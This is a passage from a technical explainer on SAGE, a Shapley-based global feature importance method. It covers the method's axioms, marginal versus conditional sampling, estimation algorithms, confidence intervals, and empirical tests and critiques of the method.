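**Symmetry** gives equal scores to two features that add the same amount to every set of the other features. Under conditional sampling, any two features that determine each other meet this condition, including exact copies. Owen and Prieur give the example of the function 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always 10⁶ times x₂. Either variable alone determines the output, so their Shapley values are equal, even though x₁'s far larger coefficient and variance make it look much more important.

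The **dummy** property gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes the payoff. Under conditional sampling, a feature the model ignores meets this condition only if it adds no information about the model's output, whichever other features are known. X3 does not meet it because X3 reveals X1.

**Additivity** means that if a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two. This condition connects SAGE to SHAP.

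Two further properties help when comparing scores. If adding a feature to any set of other features improves predictions of one label at least as much as predictions of another, its SAGE value is at least as high for the first label. SAGE values, unlike regression coefficients, also stay the same when a feature is transformed invertibly, as long as the model is adjusted to undo the transformation. For example, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit or taking the logarithm of an income doesn't change any SAGE value, because the new number carries the same information as the old one.

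The axioms apply to a payoff that someone has already chosen. They provide no basis for choosing between cross-entropy and squared error, or between conditional and marginal sampling, and they don't determine what counts as one feature.

### Averages of SHAP values, with and without the sign

SHAP usually divides a single prediction among the features. It can also divide the loss on a single labelled example, a variant that Covert and colleagues call LossSHAP. For an input x with label y, the payoff is

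v_xy(S) = ℓ(f_∅, y) − ℓ(f_S(x_S), y).

Averaged over the data, this payoff is v_f(S). The Shapley value is a weighted sum of payoffs, so we can take the average before or after computing it and get the same answer:

φ_i(v_f) = E[φ_i(v_XY)].

A SAGE value is thus the average of a feature's LossSHAP values. These can be negative for individual examples, and the average must keep their minus signs. For the witness who is right nine times in ten, dropping the signs would give about 1 bit, the value for a witness who is never wrong, instead of the correct 0.53.

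Common software instead ranks features by the average absolute value of their local scores, which *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes as the usual practice. When the local scores are ordinary SHAP values, this average measures how far a feature moves the model's output, without using the true labels.

In the coin example, one model gives a 90% probability to whatever the reliable witness reports. Another gives a 90% probability to whatever a second person reports, but this person is guessing. In both models, the report moves the predicted probability of heads from 50% to 90% or 10%, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.4. The SAGE values are 0.53 bits for the witness and −0.74 bits for the guesser. The guesser's value is negative because the second model predicts worse with the reports than it would without them.

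Mean absolute SHAP is still a sensible way to find which features drive a model's output, including those that make its predictions worse, but it doesn't measure predictive power. *Summarize with Caution* also warns that relying on averages may be especially problematic when people use explanations to check for fairness. That concern applies to SAGE too, since a feature that improves predictions for one group of people and worsens them for another could score near zero. The LossSHAP values for each group would show the difference.

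### One line fitted to every subset

There is another way to reach the same numbers, which makes it easier to compare SAGE with older methods. Suppose we want scores b_i that we can simply add up to estimate the predictive power of any set:

v_f(S) ≈ b_0 + the sum of b_i over the features in S.

Covert and colleagues call such scores additive importance measures. The scores can be exact for every set of features only if the features contribute independently of one another, so the methods differ in which sets they are designed to describe.

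Scores for single features, each tested alone, are exact for sets with at most one member. Ablation, which leaves out one feature at a time, is exact for sets missing at most one. SAGE fits all sets at once by weighted least squares. It must match the empty and full sets exactly, and every other set has the weight

π(S) = (d−1) / [C(d,|S|) · |S| · (d−|S|)].

The table compares the three for the three-bit example. Each entry in the last three columns is the sum of the known features' scores.

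| Known features | True predictive power | Single-feature scores | Leave-one-out scores | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 alone, or X3 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| X2 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| X1 and X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| X2 with X1, or X2 with X3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The leave-one-out scores are exact for every set but one, while SAGE is exact only for the empty and full sets, in the first and last rows. But the one leave-one-out error is a whole bit, and least squares penalises large errors heavily. With three features, the six sets in between all have the same weight. Their squared errors add up to 1 for the leave-one-out scores and 2/3 for SAGE, the lowest possible for scores that match the empty and full sets. SAGE is the better overall summary in this sense, but using it to predict how well X2 would do alone gives 2/3 of a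 bit, when the true value is zero.

The result also depends on how the sets are weighted. Covert and colleagues show that weighting all sets equally produces the Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power. In the example, the features' Banzhaf values are 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25 bits even though the label has only 1 bit of information.

Permutation tests belong with ablation, since they also disturb one feature at a time, but they approximate it less closely. A permutation test computes the loss for each shuffled value and then averages, whereas SAGE averages the predictions before computing the loss. If a model puts 99% probability on X1 XOR X2 and X1 is shuffled, the model is confidently wrong half the time, and the average loss rises by 3.31 bits. Averaging the predictions first gives 50% every time, so the loss rises by only 0.99 bits. A conditional permutation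 test draws plausible values for the missing feature, but it still averages losses instead of predictions.

### Regression, variance and SPVIM

Statisticians divided credit this way long before SAGE. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) traces the idea to Lindeman and colleagues in 1980 and Kruskal in 1987, neither of whom mentioned Shapley. The 1980 method, known as LMG after its authors, adds variables to a linear regression in every possible order and averages each variable's improvement to R², the share of variance that the regression explains. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) used the Shapley value explicitly to deal with correlated predictors, which can make apparently useful variables seem to contribute negatively to the fit. They fit a separate linear model to each subset of predictors.

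The related field of sensitivity analysis measures how much a function's output depends on each input, for example in an engineering simulation. In 2014, Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value to divide the variance of the output among the inputs. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* gave the resulting scores their name and studied them for dependent inputs. Shapley effects don't involve a separate label, and they equal the SAGE values for squared error when the model's own output is used as the label. With a real label, Shapley effects and SAGE values agree only when the loss is squared error and the model predicts the conditional mean.

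Researchers also disagree about how to treat correlated inputs. Owen and Prieur consider a function that returns x₁, with a second normally distributed input that has correlation ρ with the first. The unused input gets a share of ρ²/2. They think the Shapley value gives sensible answers in such cases, whereas Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, call this behaviour a serious issue. In their example, an input with a coefficient of 0.001 gets 20% of the credit because it has a correlation of 0.9 with an input whose coefficient is 1. They prefer a division rule that gives the weak input almost nothing. As with the choice of removal rule, the right answer depends on the purpose, because the weak input is a good predictor on its own but changing it would barely affect the output.

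The method most similar to SAGE is the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM), which Williamson and Feng published in the same year. It applies the same Shapley formula to universal predictive power. Performance can be measured by R², classification accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. SPVIM is therefore a property of the population, and trained models serve only to estimate it. The estimate requires training a new model for each sampled subset of features, while SAGE reuses the model it explains.

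Williamson and Feng tested whether the results depend on the type of model, using 4,000 records of intensive-care patients and 37 features to predict death in hospital. They estimated SPVIM once with boosted trees and once with neural networks, training models on 119 feature subsets each time. The two SPVIM rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.71, where 1 means identical order, compared with 0.37 for rankings by mean absolute SHAP value. A summary of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, was at the top of both SPVIM rankings, but the confidence intervals were wide.

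They conclude that SHAP averages are poor substitutes for SPVIM. But the trees and the networks may have relied on different features, so the low agreement does not necessarily mean that SHAP is at fault.

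## Computing SAGE values

Two things make a SAGE value hard to compute exactly. The formula sums over every subset of the other features, and a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ subsets. Each term also requires the restricted model f_S, which depends on conditional distributions that are unknown for real data. Covert and colleagues sample the subsets at random, which only makes the estimate less precise. They also use marginal sampling in place of the conditional distributions, and this changes what the scores measure.

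### The sampling algorithm

The algorithm first computes the model's average prediction over the dataset and starts a running total of zero for each feature. It then repeats the following round n times:

1. Draw one labelled example (x, y) from the data.
2. Draw a random order of the features.
3. Compute the loss of the average prediction on y. This is the loss with no features known.
4. Reveal the next feature in the order. Fill in the features that are still missing m times, run the model on each completed input, and compute the loss of the average of the m predictions.
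5. Add the drop in loss to that feature's total. Go back to step 4 until all features are known.

Dividing the totals by n gives the estimated SAGE values. The examples should not come from the model's training data, so *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* uses an independent evaluation sample.

In the three-bit example, suppose a round draws the input X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 1, whose label is 1, and the order X3, X2, X1. The average prediction is 50%, so the loss starts at 1 bit. Revealing X3 leaves the prediction at 50%, so X3 gets 0 bits. When X2 is also revealed, conditional sampling always fills in X1 = 1 because X3 is 1. The model now predicts the label with certainty and the loss falls to 0, so X2 gets the whole bit and X1 gets 0.

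Each round takes about d × m predictions, where d is the number of features and m the number of fillings, and produces one drop in loss for every feature. For a bike-rental dataset with 12 features, Covert and colleagues used 512 fillings, or 6,144 predictions per round. For handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and 128 fillings, a round takes more than 100,000 predictions.

A random order produces each subset with its Shapley weight, so the estimates converge to the SAGE values as n, m and the dataset grow, if the fillings come from the true conditional distribution. The variance of an estimate is σ_i²/n, where σ_i is the standard deviation of feature i's drop in loss across rounds. The algorithm can estimate σ_i as it runs and report a 95% confidence interval of about ±2σ_i/√n. It stops when the largest standard error, σ_i/√n, falls below a chosen fraction of the gap between the highest and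 lowest scores, such as 1%.

In the three-bit example, X2 gets 1 bit in two-thirds of the rounds and 0 in the others, so σ is 0.47. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is half a bit, so the rule requires a standard error below 0.005, which takes about 8,900 rounds. Halving the allowed error would take four times as many rounds. If all the features had nearly equal scores, the gap would be tiny and the algorithm would run for a very long time.

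The variance falls as 1/n for any number of fillings m, so with too few fillings the confidence intervals narrow around a wrong value. For squared error, using m predictions in place of the exact average adds Var(f(X)|x_S)/m to the expected loss. Cross-entropy can increase more, because with a single filling a confident model may assign almost no probability to the correct label.

Because a SAGE value is an average of LossSHAP values, it can also be computed by explaining every example separately and averaging the results. Covert and colleagues found that this approach took 2 to 4 orders of magnitude more model evaluations to reach the same values, a factor roughly equal to the size of the dataset. It uses many feature orderings to make each example's scores accurate, while the algorithm above uses only one per example. In their comparison, each local explanation ran until it met the 1% stopping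 rule. A looser rule would narrow the gap, as they acknowledge, but would leave the local explanations too noisy to be useful by themselves.

### What marginal sampling changes

With marginal sampling, the algorithm still converges, but to the Shapley values of a different payoff, in which E[f(x_S, X_rest)] replaces f_S.

One example is a model that computes X1 XOR X2 and ignores X3. If X1 or X2 is missing, its filled-in value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average prediction is 50%. The predictive power is therefore one bit when both X1 and X2 are known and zero otherwise. Whichever of the two is added second gets the whole bit. Each is second in half of the orderings, so the SAGE values are 1/2 bit for X1, 1/2 bit for X2 and 0 for X3.

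Other models give the same correct answers but get different marginal scores. One computes X3 XOR X2. Another computes X1 XOR X2 when X1 and X3 agree and outputs 50% when they differ, though they never differ in the data.

| Model and sampling rule | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 XOR X2, marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X3 XOR X2, marginal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X1 XOR X2, but 50% if X1 and X3 differ, marginal | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
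| Any of these models, conditional | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The first two rows correctly show which copy each model uses, and conditional sampling cannot show this. The third row is harder to defend because it depends on the model's output for inputs that cannot occur. Training does not directly constrain the output for such inputs, so when features are strongly related, marginal scores may partly reflect arbitrary behaviour.

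The link to mutual information also breaks, because an optimal model does not stay optimal when we average it over the wrong distribution.

According to Covert and colleagues, exact copies also no longer need to have equal scores, and a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. The scores still add up to the same total, because the two sampling rules agree when all features are known and when none are. The scores also still don't change when a feature is transformed invertibly.

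A simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* shows how marginal and conditional scores differ for a numerical output. The model returns 2x₁ + x₃ and ignores x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. With squared error measured against the model's own output, the marginal scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 4, 0 and 1, and the conditional scores are 2.72, 1.28 and 1. The conditional score for x₂ is 32% of x₁'s marginal score, which is the share ρ²/2 that Owen and Prieur derived, where ρ is the correlation.

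### Learning the conditional distribution

Computing the conditional version of SAGE requires estimating the conditional distributions from data. *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) describes several ways to do this. For a categorical feature, an ordinary classifier can predict it from the known features. If the features are jointly normal, one can compute the conditional distributions directly from the covariance matrix. Continuous features with nonlinear relationships need more specialised models, and for a mixture of types one can fill in the missing features one after another.

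The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) computes both versions of SAGE and lets the user choose the sampler. Its Gaussian sampler is fast but handles only numerical features. Samplers based on conditional inference trees or adversarial random forests also handle categorical features, though the forests take more time and memory.

Burk and colleagues compared xplainfi with two Python packages, fippy and sage, using 25 repetitions. On simulated data with two correlated features, xplainfi and fippy agreed closely for both versions of SAGE. On the bike-rental data, they gave some features different conditional scores, although both used a Gaussian sampler. Burk and colleagues think the likely reason is that the samplers differ slightly in implementation and were applied to categories coded as whole numbers, for which they are poorly suited. The sage package also gave a different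 pattern of marginal scores on the bike-rental data.

A surrogate model avoids sampling and needs only one evaluation per subset instead of m, but the user has to train another model, and its errors carry over into the scores.

### Reducing the number of evaluations

Luther and colleagues speed up the conditional version by skipping steps. If a feature is independent of the label given the features already known, revealing it does not reduce an optimal model's expected loss, so the algorithm can record a zero without running the model. In the three-bit example, two-thirds of the steps can be skipped, because only one of the three steps in each order reduces the expected loss.

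d-SAGE learns a causal graph of the features and the label once, then reads the independencies from the graph. On twelve synthetic datasets, it converged to the same values as the original algorithm and reduced the running time by a fraction roughly equal to the share of independencies it found.

However, it would probably fail on the three-bit example. Neither X1 nor X2 alone gives any information about Y, so no single link to Y improves the graph's fit to the data. A greedy search that starts without links and adds them one at a time would leave Y unconnected, and every score would be zero. Luther and colleagues rule out such cases with a standard assumption called faithfulness. Their theorem also covers only optimal models. With a real model, skipping a step could hide an irrelevant feature that makes predictions worse.

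KernelSAGE uses regression in place of random orders. As the last section showed, SAGE values are the coefficients of a weighted least-squares fit to the predictive power of every subset. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, draw random subsets with probabilities proportional to the weights. They observe that the weights alone determine how often a subset contains any given feature or pair of features. The sample is therefore necessary only for estimating one average per feature:

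b_i = E[v_f(S) if S contains i, and 0 if it does not].

Since the sampling treats all features alike, their solution simplifies to

φ_i = v_f(D)/d + (b_i − b̄)/(p₁ − p₂),

where b̄ is the mean of the b_i, p₁ is the chance that a sampled subset contains a particular feature, and p₂ is the chance that it contains a particular pair. Each feature starts with an equal share of the total and gains or loses according to how well the subsets that contain it perform.

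In the three-bit example, the six subsets between the empty and full sets are equally likely, so p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 1/6. With conditional sampling, only two of the six, {X1, X2} and {X2, X3}, have any predictive power, so the b_i are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, with a mean of 2/9. X2's score is 1/3 + (1/3 − 2/9)/(1/3) = 2/3, as before.

This estimator is unbiased, and its variance also falls as 1/n. The older KernelSHAP estimator also estimates p₁ and p₂ from the sample. Nobody has proved it unbiased, but in 250 runs on a census-income prediction, Covert and Lee found almost no bias and much lower variance, so they recommend it in practice. Pairing every sampled subset with its complement (the features it leaves out) reduced the variance of both estimators further. In Burk and colleagues' tests with 5 to 20 features, the sage package, which uses the regression approach, became faster as the number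 of features grew. They suggest that it converges sooner with more features.

Grouping features, which the last section described as a remedy for copies, also saves time. Dividing a 28-by-28 image into 4-by-4 patches leaves 49 players instead of 784.

### SAGE for data streams

Some models keep learning as new data arrive, for example in credit scoring or in detecting network intrusions. Scores computed last month may no longer describe such a model. One option is to rerun the algorithm on a window of recent examples, but this is slow, and the window may include outdated examples if it is too long or give noisy scores if it is too short.

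Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, instead run a single round on each new example and update the previous score:

φ_t(i) = (1 − α) φ_{t−1}(i) + α Δ_t(i).

Here Δ_t(i) is the drop in loss when the newest round reveals feature i to the current model. The weight of older rounds shrinks geometrically, halving about every 69 steps when α = 0.01. Precision therefore stops improving even if nothing in the stream changes. For independent rounds, the variance levels off at σ²α/(2 − α), which for α = 0.01 equals the variance of an average of 199 rounds. A smaller α gives smoother scores that react more slowly to change.

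The fillings also have to be recent. The marginal version of iSAGE keeps a small store of past examples and replaces a random one whenever a new example arrives. The conditional version trains one decision tree per feature to predict it from the others, and keeps a separate store at every leaf, so the fillings come from past examples that resemble the current one.

### What the confidence intervals cover

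The intervals from the sampling algorithm account only for the random choice of examples and orders. With 100 test examples, a million rounds could give very narrow intervals, but around the score for those 100 examples, which may differ from the score for the population. The intervals also leave out errors in the conditional distribution and in the model's training. Burk and colleagues use the same variances to stop xplainfi early but do not offer the intervals for statistical inference, because it is unclear how often they contain the true value.

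*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* develops intervals that account for the finite dataset. They apply to conditional SAGE when the loss is squared error and the label is the model's own output.

The method splits the data into three parts and, for each part, learns the conditional distributions from the other two. By default it uses a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's distribution but models the dependence between features as jointly normal. It then computes a local score for every example from 30 random feature orders, filling in the missing features 20 times for each subset. The estimate is the average local score, and its standard error comes from the spread of these scores across examples.

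With only 20 fillings, the usual squared loss would be too high by 1/20 of the conditional variance. The method avoids this by splitting the fillings into two halves, with average predictions v_a and v_b, and replacing (f − v)² with (f − v_a)(f − v_b). The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

The paper tests how often the 95% intervals contain the true value, using simulations with 500 examples and five features. In every row after the first, only X1 and X2 depend on each other.

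| Simulation | Coverage for X1 | Coverage for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of 0.8, X2 unused by the model | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Dependence that the Gaussian copula cannot represent | 0.80 | 0.88 |

When the features are independent, coverage is between 0.91 and 0.96 for all five. The correlated simulations had only 60 repetitions each, so a result of 0.90 is compatible with the intended 0.95, but 0.78 is not. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage stays too low even with more data because the standard error remains too small. The paper recommends grouping such features or estimating the variance by bootstrap (repeating the calculation on resampled data). The low coverage is an important limitation because correlated features are the main reason to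 use conditional sampling.

The associated test for whether a score is zero works well in the easy case. It flagged a feature with no effect in 5% of runs, as intended, and one with a small effect in 99%. On 800 samples of concrete, the method ranked age, cement and water as the most important features for predicted strength, as engineers would expect. All eight features in this dataset scored significantly above zero, as did all eight in a dataset of California house prices. A significant score doesn't show that the model uses a feature, because conditional sampling also credits features that the model ignores.

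### Errors that come from the model

A precise SAGE value for a poor model may still be a bad estimate of how much predictive information a feature carries. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* splits the error of a SAGE value, compared with the value for the optimal model, into two parts. One comes mainly from the finite test set and shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is now the number of examples. The other comes from excess loss, the amount by which a restricted model's loss exceeds that of its optimal counterpart. This second part depends on the difference in excess loss with and without the feature, averaged over subsets with the Shapley weights. The averaged difference could be zero, but there is no general reason to expect this.

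Earlier theory assumed that excess loss shrinks fast enough to ignore, which the paper argues is unrealistic for flexible models. Without helpful structure in the data, the error of a large neural network may fall more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of features. With 20 features, halving the error at that rate would take about four million times as much data. Real data often have a simpler structure that makes learning easier, but the paper considers it unlikely that excess loss shrinks fast enough even then.

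One remedy is to train several models, for instance on random resamples of the data. We could then explain each model and average the scores, or average the predictions and explain the combined model. The results differ because loss is not a linear function of the prediction. Suppose the true probability of a label is 50%, and two models predict 30% and 70%. Each has an excess loss of 0.13 bits, so their average excess loss is also 0.13 bits. Averaging their predictions gives 50%, which has no excess loss.

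The paper compared the two strategies on simulated data with 20 features, using random forests and small neural networks. It repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds and computed the reference scores from 100,000 examples. Explaining the combined model gave more accurate SAGE values and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging the explanations sometimes had lower variance, but its larger bias outweighed this.

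A further test predicted body mass index from 50 blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten boosted-tree models explained 54% of the variance on average, and their combination explained 62%. The main comparison used leave-one-out scores instead of SAGE. Two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass had higher importance in the combined model, whereas the averaged explanations' error bars largely overlapped zero.

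For marginal SAGE, the paper's theorem requires every combination of feature values to have a probability density above some minimum. This excludes features that are exact copies of one another and limits how strongly features can depend on one another. The conditional version does not need this assumption. Combining models also suits only some purposes. It helps a biologist who wants to learn about proteins, but not an auditor, who has to explain the model in use, including its errors.

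## What SAGE scores show, and what they do not

In 2020, Covert and colleagues tested whether SAGE values reflect how much each feature helps prediction. They used five datasets: bike rentals, credit quality, a bank's marketing calls, handwritten digits (MNIST) and gene activity in 556 breast cancer samples. They compared SAGE with several simpler methods, including permutation tests, ablation (leaving out one feature and retraining) and univariate predictors, which score each feature by how well a model predicts from it alone.

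### Summed scores and retrained models

If SAGE scores measure predictive power, a model trained on features with a high total score should perform well. Covert and colleagues tested this by training a new model on each of many random feature subsets, 1,500 for MNIST and 5,000 for each of the other datasets. They then computed the correlation between the models' performance and the total scores of their features.

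| Method | Bank marketing | Bike rentals | Credit quality | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation test | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| Univariate predictors | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Ablation | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

SAGE came first on three datasets and second on the other two, but it never beat the best alternative by more than 0.002. Only ablation did clearly worse, and only on the three datasets with the most features. The test is also lenient, because even a method that gave every feature the same positive score would probably show a positive correlation. The subsets varied widely in size, and larger subsets tend to have higher total scores and produce better models. On MNIST all the correlations are low, probably because accuracy levels off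 once a model has enough pixels, while the summed scores keep rising.

A second MNIST test separated the methods better. Covert and colleagues retrained models on only the highest-scoring pixels, then on only the lowest-scoring ones. SAGE was best at finding important pixels. Univariate predictors were best at finding unimportant pixels. SAGE also did well at this, but most other methods failed.

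They also used SAGE to find errors in data. For a model of the bank's marketing calls, they made three faulty test sets, one with the month shifted by one and two with the call length in the wrong unit. Accuracy fell each time, and comparing the SAGE values with those from clean data showed which column was responsible. Model-based scores suit this task because the goal is to find which input is making this particular model less accurate. However, each test set had only one faulty column, and SAGE values from clean data were available for comparison.

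The breast cancer result is harder to judge because Covert and colleagues picked some of the 50 genes by hand for their known associations with the disease and drew the rest at random. BCL11A, which is associated with an aggressive form of the disease, had the highest SAGE value, and BRCA1 and BRCA2 also ranked highly. This is encouraging, but ranking known genes above random ones is much easier than finding them among all human genes.

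All these experiments used marginal sampling, which breaks the link between SAGE values and mutual information, and none compared a score with a known number of bits. The experiments show that marginal scores can be useful guides to predictive power, but they don't test the information-theoretic interpretation.

### Simulations with known answers

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) comes closer to such a test because it uses conditional SAGE on simulated data whose true Shapley values are known. It measures squared error, so the values are in units of variance instead of bits. The paper mainly studies tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that read labelled rows of a new table as context and predict without fitting any parameters to that table. It compares two of them, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and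 an elastic net.

Each simulated table for SAGE had ten normally distributed features. Two formed a redundant pair that affected the label only through their average. A third affected the label directly, and a fourth was its proxy, correlated with it but absent from the formula for the label. The other six were irrelevant. The correlation within each pair was 0, 0.5 or 0.9, the training set had 200 or 1,000 rows, and the study repeated every combination 50 times.

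The label was a linear function of the inputs, a threshold function (terms count only when positive), a nonlinear sum of a square and a sine, or a product. If k features were truly informative, the first number in each cell below is the share of them that SAGE ranked in its top k. The second is the rank correlation between estimated and true values among the four features in the two pairs.

| Model | Linear | Threshold | Nonlinear | Product |
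|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.97 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.74 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.97 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.72 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.59 |
| LightGBM | 0.97 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.68 |
| CatBoost | 0.97 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.70 |
| Elastic net | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.49 / −0.04 | 0.36 / −0.01 |

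With a suitable model, SAGE nearly always found the informative features but was less reliable at ordering them. One reason is that the true values can be close together. In the linear case with a correlation of 0.9, they are 0.595 for the direct feature, 0.475 for each member of the redundant pair and 0.405 for the proxy. The estimates used only 128 test rows, so noise could easily reverse such small differences. Any estimate that separates the two tied features, even slightly, also lowers the rank correlation.

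The elastic net failed on the product because it cannot represent products. Its excess error was about as large as the whole signal, so it had learned almost nothing, and its 0.36 is what picking features at random would give. More than half of its total score (ignoring signs) went to features whose true value was zero, compared with about 12% for the tabular foundation models and about 20% for XGBoost and LightGBM.

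These results support reading conditional SAGE as an estimate of predictive information, but the study's conditions were favourable. It used the true conditional distributions, which nobody has for real data, and all the features were continuous and normally distributed. It also left out SAGE for tables with 50 features because it required too much computation.

### Credit for features that add nothing new

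In the simulations, giving the proxy a positive score counted as correct. Reyero Lobo and colleagues think it should count as an error. Conditional SAGE violates their minimal axiom, which requires that a feature score zero if and only if it adds nothing to the others. In their simplest example, the label depends on only one of two features, which have a correlation of 0.6. The unneeded feature still gets 18% of the credit in theory, and its estimated score was also clearly positive. A scientist who treated every positive score as a discovery would report the unneeded feature as one.

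Their experiments show the same problem with ten correlated features. For a feature outside the formula, leave-one-out methods and marginal SAGE gave scores near zero, but conditional SAGE did not. On the bike-rental data, conditional SAGE gave credit to the year, which they argue has no predictive value. That argument relies partly on the scores of the methods under test, so they also added an artificial feature that was correlated with the others but irrelevant by construction, and got similar results.

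They discuss two alternatives that satisfy the axiom. Surplus SAGE, which Ewald and colleagues proposed, counts only the predictive power lost by removing a feature from the full set. Marginal SAGE satisfies the axiom because an optimal model ignores a feature that adds nothing to the others. For a fitted model, their proof assumes that any reliance on such features disappears as the training data grow, and their experiments with several kinds of model support this.

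An example from *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* shows the drawback of each choice. Let Z and W be independent standard normal variables, let Y be their product plus noise, and let Q be a proxy for Z. The table gives an optimal model's scores when Q has a correlation of 0.9 with Z.

| Method | Z | W | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
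| Surplus SAGE | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Marginal SAGE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 | 1 |

Surplus SAGE gives Q a score of zero, but it also gives Z a very low score, which would fall towards zero as Q became a better copy of Z. This is the original problem with leaving out one feature at a time. Marginal SAGE avoids it here, but its scores describe the model's function and no longer measure information.

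The study responds to the objection by arguing that giving Q a share of the credit is justified. Q explains 81% of the signal when W is known and Z is missing, and a hospital that could not afford to measure Z would want to know that. The minimal axiom is right for someone deciding whether to measure Q as well as Z and W. Conditional SAGE applies to a broader question, so a positive score is not evidence that a feature is necessary.

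### Choosing features by their scores

People often select features by keeping those with the highest importance scores. In *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen question using Shapley values for this purpose and give simple counterexamples in which the axioms make the values less suitable for it. The basic difficulty is that a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all subsets, whereas feature selection requires one good subset.

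Suppose the label records the results of flipping two independent coins, one fair and one that lands heads nine times in ten. Two features are copies of the fair coin's result, and a third records the biased coin's. The copies share one bit, so each has a SAGE value of 0.5, while the third feature has 0.47. Keeping the two features with the highest scores selects both copies, which together carry one bit. Replacing either copy with the third feature would give 1.47 bits.

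Selecting features with a cutoff can work even worse. In the version of the three-bit example with nine copies of X1, X2 has a SAGE value of 0.9 bits and each copy has about 0.01. Dropping every feature below 0.05 bits would leave only X2, which predicts nothing by itself.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a related argument about explanations of single predictions. It counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to a set that accounts for the prediction and has no redundant members, and it reports that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Because the paper covers only single predictions by classifiers, it doesn't directly show how often SAGE misleads. The MNIST experiment suggests that choosing features by SAGE value can work well, but retraining on the selected features and a few alternatives is a much safer way to choose. Reyero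 Lobo and colleagues add that keeping the top few features doesn't control the number of false discoveries.

### The same score for redundancy and synergy

Averaging also hides why a feature received its score. Two features that together carry one bit about the label could both be copies of the label, two bits whose XOR gives the label, or the results of two independent coin flips, each with half a bit of entropy, that together make up the label.

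| Relationship | Information alone | Information given the other feature | SAGE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Independent parts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All six features have the same SAGE value, but removing one loses no information in the first case, makes prediction impossible in the second, and loses half the information in the third.

In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman make a broader version of this criticism. They see no clear reason why importance should add up across features when features interact, or why the axioms should refer to every possible submodel. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean.

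With an optimal classifier and conditional sampling, a SAGE value is the average number of bits a feature adds, but the feature may never add that exact amount. In the three-bit example, X1 has a value of 1/6 bit, although it always adds either nothing or a whole bit.

To distinguish the three cases in the table, software could report each feature's SAGE value alongside the information the feature carries alone and the information it adds when all the others are known. With more features, these two measures are not always enough. X1 scores zero on both because it adds information only when X2 is the only other feature known. The sampling algorithm already computes these intermediate gains, so software could report how they vary as well as their average.

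### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether Shapley scores should use marginal or conditional sampling. Some favor marginal sampling because conditional sampling can give credit to features that the model ignores. Others favor conditional sampling because marginal sampling can test the model on impossible inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, still others concluded that having two incompatible versions is a fundamental problem for Shapley-based attribution.

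Chen and colleagues disagree. They call marginal scores true to the model and conditional scores true to the data, and they choose between them based on the purpose, as in the loan and gene tests from the first section.

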